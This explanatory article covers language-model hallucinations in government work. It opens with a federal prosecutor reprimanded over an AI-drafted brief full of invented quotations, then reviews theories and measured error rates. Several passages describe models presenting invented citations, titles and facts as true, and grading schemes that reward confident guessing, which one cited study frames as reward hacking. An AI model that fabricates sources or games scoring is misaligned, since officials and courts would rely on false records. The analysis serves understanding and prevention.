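# Officials, Deadlines and False Information from Language Models

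## The problem, shown in one government lawyer's case

Government staff use AI chatbots to draft reports, legal briefs, summaries and decisions. Some of what the chatbots write is false but reads much like the rest. If nobody checks the output against a source, the false parts end up in official documents that other people rely on.

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue a passage by repeatedly producing likely next words. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. A model composes a quotation from a court opinion the same way it composes any other sentence, which is partly why the quotation may be one that no court ever wrote. Here, "official" means anyone who writes or decides on behalf of a public body, including judges, police officers and government lawyers. A consultant whom a government hires is a contractor.

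Rudy Renfer, an official in this sense, represented the federal government in court for 17 years as an Assistant US Attorney in the Eastern District of North Carolina. In December 2025 he filed a brief that he had prepared with an AI tool and had not checked. He said he was working on several briefs at once, saved another document over his draft, panicked, and used the tool to catch up. The judge did not believe this account, and the judge's reasons matter for any general claim about deadlines.

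### What was false in the brief

Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel, sued the Department of Defense over a policy that ended coverage of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs for some people on TRICARE for Life, a military health plan. On 9 December he asked the court to add documents to the administrative record, the material an agency had before it when it made its decision. Renfer filed the government's opposition on 23 December. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina went through the errors in that brief in the *Amended Order* (2026).

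The errors he listed were in Renfer's use of three real decisions by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina.

Renfer quoted a statement from *Ohio Valley* (2009), an environmental permit case, that review "is limited to" the record before the agency. The actual sentence has "typically limited", and it comes from a passage on why courts in cases of that kind are often willing to look outside the record. That passage, if anything, helps the other side. Renfer also put "mere allegations", "must have considered" and "may exist" in quotation marks, but none of these phrases appears in the opinion.

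*Dow AgroSciences* (2011) concerned whether a court could review an opinion by the National Marine Fisheries Service, not whether material could be added to a record. Renfer attributed to it a sentence about a "broad right of discovery" that it does not contain and two holdings that the Fourth Circuit never made. He also cited pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club* (2018) for a point that does not appear in the opinion, which ends on page 295.

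A fabricated citation refers to a case that does not exist. Renfer's citations were unsupported, meaning that they referred to real cases that do not contain what he cited them for. Several also came with invented quotations. Because the cases were real, a colleague who typed the three names into a legal database would have found them all, and might well have stopped there. Numbers accepted that the legal positions in the brief were valid, but the support for them was false, and every false passage he listed favored the government.

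Fivehouse, who was representing himself, caught the errors. He is a lawyer and a former staff judge advocate, a legal adviser in the armed forces. According to FindLaw, he noticed that the brief did not read like the sources it cited. He raised the invented quotations and misstated holdings in his reply, and the court checked and agreed with him. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) quotes a later email in which he wrote that he had flagged "a few case misrepresentations" and that the court had identified "the most significant issues".

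The court had by then looked beyond the December brief. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Show Cause Order* (2026), which required Renfer to explain why he should not face sanctions, Numbers listed four more of his filings in the same lawsuit. Two contained an invented quotation attributed to a 1990 Fourth Circuit case, and the other two contained invented text from a Defense Department regulation. Three of the four have lower docket numbers than Fivehouse's motion of 9 December, so Renfer had filed them before the motion that led to the panic he described. Nobody has established where the invented quotations came from. Renfer said of the 1990 case that he had found stronger language in another decision and forgotten to change the citation, an explanation Numbers found "difficult to believe". Numbers's final ruling covers only the December brief.

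### What Renfer told the court

When the court first ordered him to respond, Renfer wrote that he had "inadvertently included incorrect citations". He called the error "clerical", blamed the accidental filing of an unfinished draft, and did not mention AI. He asked the court to strike the false passages or accept a substitute, which he described as the brief the government had meant to file.

Renfer did not mention it in his opening statement at the hearing on 10 March 2026 either. It came out when Numbers went through the errors with him one at a time. Renfer then testified that he had discovered on 22 December that he had saved another filing over his draft, had "panicked", and had used AI to catch up. He said he "could have sworn" that he had edited the result. The Bloomberg Government report *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) also quotes him as saying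 he had "put too much on myself at the same time".

Most summaries understate the uncertainty about how much of the brief the tool wrote. Law360's *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors* (2026) reports Renfer's claim that he never asked it to draft the brief outright, only to identify the legal issues in Fivehouse's filing, and that he used the answer as an outline. Judge Numbers found that Renfer had used the tool to draft the brief and had admitted doing so. The judge's version more easily explains the invented quotations, though a chatbot's list of issues can also include false citations.

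Numbers found the story of the panic not credible, largely because Renfer still had time to respond. The local rules gave him 21 days, which put the deadline at 30 December. He said he had discovered the loss on the 22nd, and he filed on the 23rd, a week early. The judge concluded that Renfer had knowingly and intentionally submitted a document containing fabricated material. He reasoned that Renfer chose to use the tool and to file the result, that invented authority is now a foreseeable product of such tools, and that a lawyer cannot use his own failure to check as an excuse. He did not point to evidence that Renfer had recognised each quotation as false when he filed it, but he counted Renfer's evasiveness afterwards as further evidence of intent.

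Numbers sanctioned Renfer with a public reprimand. He wrote that he would ordinarily have gone further, but he did not add a fine because losing the job had already cost Renfer more than the few thousand dollars that courts typically impose.

Accounts differ on whether Renfer resigned or was fired. He told the court on 10 March that he had decided to leave, and headlines that night described this as a resignation. But a spokesperson for the US Attorney's Office, his employer, confirmed to Law360 that the office had terminated him on 11 March (*Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*, 2026). Numbers, citing news reports, also wrote that the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing. Both accounts can be true if he announced his departure and the department fired him before it took effect, as ABA Journal reported in *Federal judge limits sanction for DOJ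 attorney fired over AI errors*.

Reports also differ on the date of the reprimand. Law360, writing on Tuesday 28 April, placed it on Monday, while ABA Journal placed it on Tuesday. The amended version is dated 7 May but only corrects a typographical error on the first page, so the decision itself dates from late April. In November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office referred two unnamed lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI. Bloomberg Law noted that one of the two summaries matches Renfer's case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026).

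### The general argument

It would be easy to file all this under one lawyer's bad judgment. There is also a more general explanation, on which cases like Renfer's are what one should expect when officials use language models under ordinary working conditions. It has four premises:

1. Language models produce plausible falsehoods in the kind of work that officials do.
2. People tend to accept fluent text, that is, text that is easy to read and understand, whether or not it is true.
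3. Deadlines, and tasks that are unwanted or complicated, reduce checking.
4. The checks that remain often miss this kind of error.

Therefore false material enters official documents.

Renfer's case supports these premises very unevenly.

The case is good evidence that a model can produce plausible falsehoods in an official's work. The misquotation from *Ohio Valley* differs from the real sentence by only a few words, and an appeals court might have reached the invented holdings. But an error rate can't be estimated from one brief. Judge Numbers did not name the tool in his order, so it is unclear whether it was a current model or an old one, or whether it had access to a legal database. There is also no record of what Renfer typed into it.

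The case offers almost no evidence for the claim that people accept fluent text. Renfer testified that he believed he had edited the draft, and the judge found that he filed it without verifying it. Neither account has him reading the draft and finding it convincing. Fivehouse, the one person known to have read the brief closely, was suspicious of it because of how it read. But he had spent a career with sources of that kind, and a less experienced reader might have noticed nothing.

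The case is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, even though Renfer's account fits the premise. He said he had too many briefs, lost a draft, panicked and took a shortcut. But he gave that account under threat of sanctions, and Numbers, the judge who heard it, rejected it. A draft lost in late December also cannot explain the invented quotations in three earlier filings. Renfer may well have been juggling several motions, and a heavy workload can leave less time for checking even when no single deadline is close, but Numbers did not find that it did so here.

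The work was not complicated either. Numbers called it "basic", and Renfer told the court that he had nothing to gain from false citations to such mundane law. If the nature of the task played a part, its dullness probably mattered more than its difficulty, but this is a guess, because no one asked him whether he had wanted to do it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the remaining checks miss such errors. No check stopped the brief before filing. Renfer did not verify the quotations and told his legal assistant to file the document. The US Attorney, W. Ellis Boyle, told the court that his office recognised a problem only when the judge ordered Renfer to respond. In a memo that March, he told his staff to verify every quotation personally, "with your eyes in an actual case". The checks after filing worked because the opposing party objected and the court read the opinions.

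They worked under favourable conditions. Fivehouse had the training to be suspicious, and he cared enough to come out of retirement to bring the case. Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had detected the false authority. In the amended order, he wrote that some judges may lack the time and resources to verify every citation, and that not every client can pay a lawyer to study each case an opponent cites.

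One discovered case cannot show how often such checks fail. Errors that nobody notices lead to no hearing or reprimand, so the known cases make the checks look more reliable than they are, and there is no way to tell from those cases by how much. Some errors in this lawsuit apparently went unnoticed at first. The two orders record no objection to the invented quotations in Renfer's three earlier filings until the December brief gave the court a reason to review them.

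## What a hallucination is and why language models produce them

The invented quotations in Renfer's December brief were probably hallucinations. A hallucination is language model output that presents as fact something that is false or that the model's sources do not support. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none came with a warning or a request for more context.

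The definition has two halves because writers use two tests, truth and support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the truth test and defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Under the support test, even a true statement fails if nothing in the training text or the user's documents backs it up. Official work needs to pass both. Renfer's legal positions were valid, but his citations failed the support test.

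The words "presents as fact" leave out fiction that a user asks for, and also a guess that the output marks as a guess.

### Lies, outdated facts, copied errors and bullshit

The definition of a hallucination doesn't involve belief or intent, whereas a lie requires a speaker who thinks a statement is false and wants somebody to believe it. A reader can therefore identify a hallucination by comparing the text with the facts and with its sources, without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

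An outdated fact was true when somebody wrote it down. For example, an official might ask for the income limit of a benefit and get last year's figure. A copied error was false from the start, but a person made it, and the model repeats it from its training text or from a document it was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded their 2026 article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the old computing phrase "garbage in, garbage out" for copied errors.

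Read literally, the definition covers both kinds of error, since in both the output presents something false as fact. They still deserve separate names, because someone who searches for last year's income limit will find a real page that lists it, while someone who searches for an invented court case will find no such case. They also need different remedies, since newer documents correct outdated figures but do much less to stop a model from inventing figures.

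"Bullshit" is a technical term here, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to steer people away from it, while Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. The post introduces a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply the idea to chatbots. They call text "soft" bullshit if its producer has no concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the producer also intends to mislead people about its aims. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and argue more tentatively that it is hard bullshit, because its designers built it to seem like a normal conversation partner. They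 dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system perceives things and that false output is a malfunction, when the same process produces both true and false sentences.

That last point is right, but the replies have some merit. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit, and that the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject describing chatbots as hallucinating, confabulating or bullshitting, even metaphorically, because they think the human mind is the wrong comparison.

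Frankfurt's term "bullshit" describes how a text came about, while "hallucination" describes a particular statement in it, a useful difference for someone checking a document. A chatbot's draft could be entirely bullshit and contain no hallucination, if every sentence happened to be true and its sources supported it.

### The forms that matter in official documents

Apart from fabricated and unsupported citations, the false material that reaches official documents mostly takes one of these forms:

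- An altered quotation keeps most of the original words and changes, adds or drops a few.
- An invented fact is a false name, date, figure or event.
- An unfaithful summary adds something that the document does not contain, or omits something that changes its meaning.

The forms overlap. Renfer's misquotation of *Ohio Valley*, which dropped the word "typically", was both an altered quotation and an unsupported citation.

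Omissions are the hardest to fit under the definition, because a missing sentence is not a statement. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission becomes a hallucination only when the remaining text makes a claim that the source does not. For example, if residents told a council that they would support a bus lane provided the parking stayed, the summary "residents supported the bus lane" misreports what they said, even though each word in it comes from the original.

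Some cases are harder to place.

A language model may support a true claim with an invented source. The citation is then a hallucination but the claim is not, because the citation falsely implies that a certain document exists and says a certain thing. An official who finds the invented source should delete it, and may be able to keep the claim after finding a real source.

A real report cited with a dead link is harder to classify. The agency may have moved the page, leaving the address outdated, or the model may have made up an address in the style of the agency's website. An archive of old web pages can sometimes show which happened. In either case the report exists, so the citation is not fabricated.

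A language model may quote a decision correctly but attribute the quotation to the wrong court. If the output names a different decision that does not contain the words, the citation is unsupported. If it names the right decision and gets only the court wrong, the court is an invented fact. Lawyers cannot treat this as a clerical error, because a decision binds some courts and is only persuasive in others, depending on which court issued it.

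Renfer's claim that he had forgotten to change a citation in an earlier filing shows a limit of the definition. If the claim had been true, the same text on the page would have been a human error rather than a hallucination.

### How a model writes a reference that does not exist

In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, with DeepSeek placing the degree at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007.

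ChatGPT's answer has the right university and field and nearly the right year, but it names a document that nobody wrote. The way developers build these systems explains how an answer can be partly right and still include a made-up document.

1. Developers train a model on a huge body of text. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Nothing in this process labels a sentence as true or false.
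2. Patterns that recur many thousands of times come through strongly. A dissertation title in computer science draws on a fairly small vocabulary, and a university and a year tend to follow it. A court citation has an even stricter form: two names with "v." between them, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page number, a court and a year.
3. No pattern connects a particular person with a particular title, or a case with its page number. If the model has not stored that one connection firmly, its probabilities spread over many titles that would suit.
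4. A user asks for the title. In ordinary writing, the words "the title of his dissertation is" nearly always lead on to a title, and hardly ever to an admission that the writer has no idea. So some title or other is the likely continuation.
5. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "Boosting", a phrase like "Online Algorithms" is likely, because the two topics often occur together. Every token fits the ones before it, and at no step does the program compare the finished title with a library catalogue.

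If the user then asks what the dissertation argued, the model has to continue a text that already contains the invented title, and a plausible abstract is the natural continuation. Making the program always pick the most probable token doesn't solve this, because the most probable title can also be wrong.

Altered quotations probably arise in a similar way. A model that has stored a passage imperfectly may replace the exact words with more common phrasing, and lawyers presumably write "is limited to" far more often than "is typically limited to". It is unknown whether this happened in Renfer's brief.

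Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of human text, whatever the mechanism. They think it would be a mistake to blame the word-by-word procedure, and point out that people also produce one word at a time.

### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

Kalai and Nachum wrote the preprint with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and Edwin Zhang, and three of the four worked at OpenAI. Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage described above, which produces what developers call a base model. They compare the task of generating a valid statement with the task of answering yes or no when asked whether a given statement is valid.

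Any model that can generate statements can also attempt to judge whether a statement is valid. It answers "valid" if the probability it assigns to the statement is above some threshold. So if judging validity is hard for a certain kind of fact, the model must also make errors when it generates statements of that kind.

To make this exact, the authors divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They imagine a test in which half of the items come from valid training text and half are random picks from E. The model's answer is "valid" when it gives an item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

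error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the base model's output that is false. The fraction |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of genuine text that does. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the gap were large, scaling the probabilities up or down would fit the training text better.

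The factor of 2 follows from the test's weighting, which gives each false statement a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its weight in the test. For true statements that the model wrongly rejects, the proof also relies on calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much of its output below the threshold as genuine text does. Valid statements can make up very little of that output, since there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be false.

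Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's date of birth, the model cannot decline to answer, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, a misclassification rate of 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 363/364. The real error rate is 364/365. This can be calculated without the theorem, but the example shows how tight the bound can be, and the bound also covers less obvious cases.

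"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many facts are like the missing birthday, using a method from Alan Turing that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a clerk logs every question the public asks, and a fifth of the entries are questions that came up only once, then roughly a fifth of tomorrow's questions will be new to the clerk. The same reasoning applies to facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

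The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is an estimate of how much the text missed altogether. A model may have stored those facts perfectly well, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The bound also has corrections, which can be large. One of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, lowers the bound by almost 12 percentage points at a million examples and by about 1.5 at a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and independent of each other, as birthdays more or less are.

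Officials work with many facts of this kind. The 2026 article mentions town meeting notes as a likely place to find details that appear only once, and case files and small agencies' budget lines are presumably similar. Capital cities, by contrast, appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

References fit the theory less well. Kalai and colleagues concede that authors publicise their work, so a publication usually turns up in many places and the share of references seen only once should be low. Models have invented a great many references anyway. The paper suggests that models represent this kind of information poorly, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Published appeals decisions presumably pose the same problem for the theory, because later courts keep citing them.

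Poor representation is a familiar source of error in machine learning. The preprint illustrates it with the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. A later model from the same company, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. So some errors of this kind go away with a better model. But the theory gives no rate for them, and poor representation is so far more a label than a measured explanation for fabricated citations, the best-known kind of hallucination in official work.

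### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further to answer questions helpfully and accurately. This second stage, post-training, removes many errors, including some common misconceptions that the model picked up from its training text. A model could also learn at this stage to answer "I don't know". One explanation for why it often doesn't is that the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer.

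Most such tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On a birthday question, a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, and "I don't know" has none. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses scores about three points and produces about 997 false birthdays. It still ranks above a model that declines to answer, which produces no false birthdays but scores zero.

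Now let a wrong answer cost something. The authors propose a penalty of t/(1−t) points, where t is a level of confidence that the examiner chooses. If the probability that an answer is right is c, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the level the examiner set.

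| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores zero in every row. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.)

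Nine of the ten widely used tests in the study gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale on which an honest but unhelpful reply could score lower than one judged fair despite factual errors.

Scoring by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes far more errors, as happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the paper's run, the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if one point is subtracted for each error, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. A model's willingness to guess also depends on its instructions. When both models were told that only correct answers earned credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. It slightly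 surpassed o4-mini on accuracy, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

The authors also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model generated two answers, compared them, and replied "I don't know" if they disagreed. This cut errors for all four. It also cut accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer who wants to rank first on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule for errors, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty.

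It helps if officials state the stakes, but that alone is not enough. Telling GPT-5 about a one-point penalty, without the safeguard, raised its penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by never answering. Their makers have since released newer models, so the figures are dated.

The arithmetic of the grading argument is correct, but it is less certain that grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. The experiments show that accuracy scores discourage a safeguard, but not how much of any model's behaviour those scores caused. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". As an AI company, it also has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that spreads the blame over everyone's tests.

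Better evidence comes from changing the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate partial credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. This supports both the incentive account and Fisher's view that the tendency depends on how developers make the model. However, the experiments included mathematics problems, and a program can mark answers to those in a way that it can't mark a draft policy brief.

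### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to have proved that no one can eliminate hallucination from language models. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the correct output for every input. Both the model and the function must be computable, meaning that a program could produce their outputs.

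Proofs of this type use a diagonal argument. In its simplest form, the argument numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines a truth function whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. No model can learn every computable function, and "Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate.

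In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) concludes from this that a model cannot eliminate hallucination by internal means, such as reasoning step by step, and so needs outside aids and human intervention.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe an easily built program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. This is consistent with their theorem, which implies that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, meaning that it is poorly calibrated in their sense. Post-training can give up that kind of calibration.

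The two sides disagree mostly about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it does whenever the question has an answer, because the reply does not match that answer. Under the definition that Kalai and colleagues use, and by ordinary standards, it does not, because the reply is not false. An official who gets "I don't know" loses some time but puts nothing false in the file, so for official documents it is a better reply than a false answer.

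However, a program that declines to answer almost everything is safe but nearly useless. Theoretical work that the preprint cites found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Developers can choose how to balance these two failures, but more cautious chatbots do not obviously do better in the market.

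Later papers mostly dispute how often errors occur rather than whether they can. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but deny that it explains the problems people meet in practice, since a model may be wrong about infinitely many possible questions that hardly anybody asks. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) ties the claim to an open world, roughly one that keeps producing situations the training text did not cover, as government work surely does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two explanations: fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline of hallucination, and scoring that rewards confident answers amplifies it.

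Even a low error rate per statement adds up over a document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each citation right 98% of the time and that its errors are independent. A report with twenty citations would then contain at least one false citation about a third of the time.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to draw on when it answers. Many office chatbots and legal research tools work this way. The software turns the user's request into a search query, and a search engine or an index of the agency's own files returns the passages that match best. The software then adds those passages to the prompt with the user's request, and the model generates its answer from that prompt.

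Retrieval makes invented sources less likely because the case name and page number are in the model's input, and copying them is much easier than reconstructing them from training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations.

Letting a language model search for sources does not eliminate hallucinations. When the search finds nothing suitable, the model still tends to answer, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a guess whether or not the model searched first. The model also often writes the search query, and can get it wrong. Finally, the index may hold a regulation that the agency has since repealed, so the model can report it accurately and still mislead the official.

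Retrieval helps least when a model misreads its sources. Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training text or the outside world. Retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so a model makes an intrinsic error when it turns a proposal into a decision, adds up a column wrongly or attributes one party's argument to the judge. According to the preprint, search may not help with these errors.

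Retrieval can therefore replace fabricated citations with real ones that do not support the claim. Suppose a tool had found the right page of *Ohio Valley* but supplied only the sentence about review being "typically limited" to the record. A model could still drop "typically", and it would not have seen the surrounding discussion of why courts look beyond the record. The link beneath the answer would still have opened a genuine Fourth Circuit opinion.

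## How often current models are wrong on officials' work

Published error rates for recent language models run from under 1% to over 80%. Much of the variation comes from the task, whether the models could search, and what the testers counted as an error. The four tasks that matter most for officials are recalling facts, supplying references, summarising documents and answering questions about public services.

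### Recalling facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) tests how well models recall facts in law, health, business and other fields without web search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so the model got about 22% wrong and declined or only partially answered the other 10%.

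Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Carbon's was 11%. If *a* is the share it got right, then

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon gave under a quarter as many false answers as Fable because it left over a third of the questions without a full answer.

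The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one, not how many of all its answers are false. Fable's rate is about 69% (22 out of 32), although it got more than two thirds of all the questions right. In spring 2026 the newsletter writer karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, quoted rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and called GPT-5.5 the worst flagship model for citation work. The test doesn't ask for citations, so the conclusion about citation work is an extrapolation.

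Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it was wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions. But it was not among the top three on net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of them correctly.

Everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors than these, since Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy. Error rates are far lower in OpenAI's own tests, which use prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, summarising the system card for GPT-5.2 (the developer's report on its tests of the model), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. An AI grader with web access marked the claims.

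OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the company's autumn 2026 flagship, Astra, on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The testers recorded whether Astra made any error, and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. It made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on this sample are much higher than in normal use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

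OpenAI's sample also contains only errors that users noticed, so the test shows progress on conspicuous errors and says much less about convincing ones.

### Supplying references

The best-known figures on fabricated citations date from 2023 and describe models that are now outdated. Walters and Wilder asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Among the references that did exist, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, as George (2026) notes in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

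Naser (2026) ran a larger and newer test for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asking ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models could not use search. Naser looked up 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and counted a reference as hallucinated if no database held a close enough match. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

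Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini improved greatly on GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%. Most of the ten models are small and cheap, and none is a leading model of autumn 2026.

The rates are also somewhat too high. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the supposedly hallucinated references, 8 turned out to be real. His strict threshold also excluded "probable" matches, nearly all of which were genuine in a similar check.

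All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. This is a problem for anyone drafting a policy paper, who usually wants the latest evidence. The size of the difference is unclear, because Naser gives rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 42% in his main results unless the comparison covers only part of the data.

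Models also fabricate references more often on obscure topics. In an experiment that Naser cites, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, compared with 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Legal references, the kind in Renfer's brief, are harder to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study, reports that 17.87% of legal citations were fabricated when the prompt was neutral, the lowest rate of any subject. But when the prompt signalled that citations were expected, as a legal brief does more or less by definition, the legal rate overtook the academic one and came within a percentage point of the medical one.

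The 17.87% figure also understates how often the models fabricate citations, because the authors did not count a citation as fabricated if they could not check it. Scholarly references can almost always be checked in open databases, but legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often. The figures also combine finished models with base models that had not been through post-training, so they don't describe any product an official would use. The authors decline to give one headline rate for all subjects.

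A model can also do more damage without becoming less accurate. In a test without internet access, *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models released in 2025 with their 2026 successors from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The newer models cited far more. The number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs, several-fold in three of them, even where the share of fakes did not rise. The paper speculates that developers now train models to cite sources found with a search tool, and that the models keep producing citations when the tool is missing. If that is right, an office that switches off web search for security reasons may get more fabricated references than it expects.

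When language models can search the web, they usually give links as references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten systems that could search. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and the researchers concluded that these addresses had probably never existed. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these addresses may be genuine.

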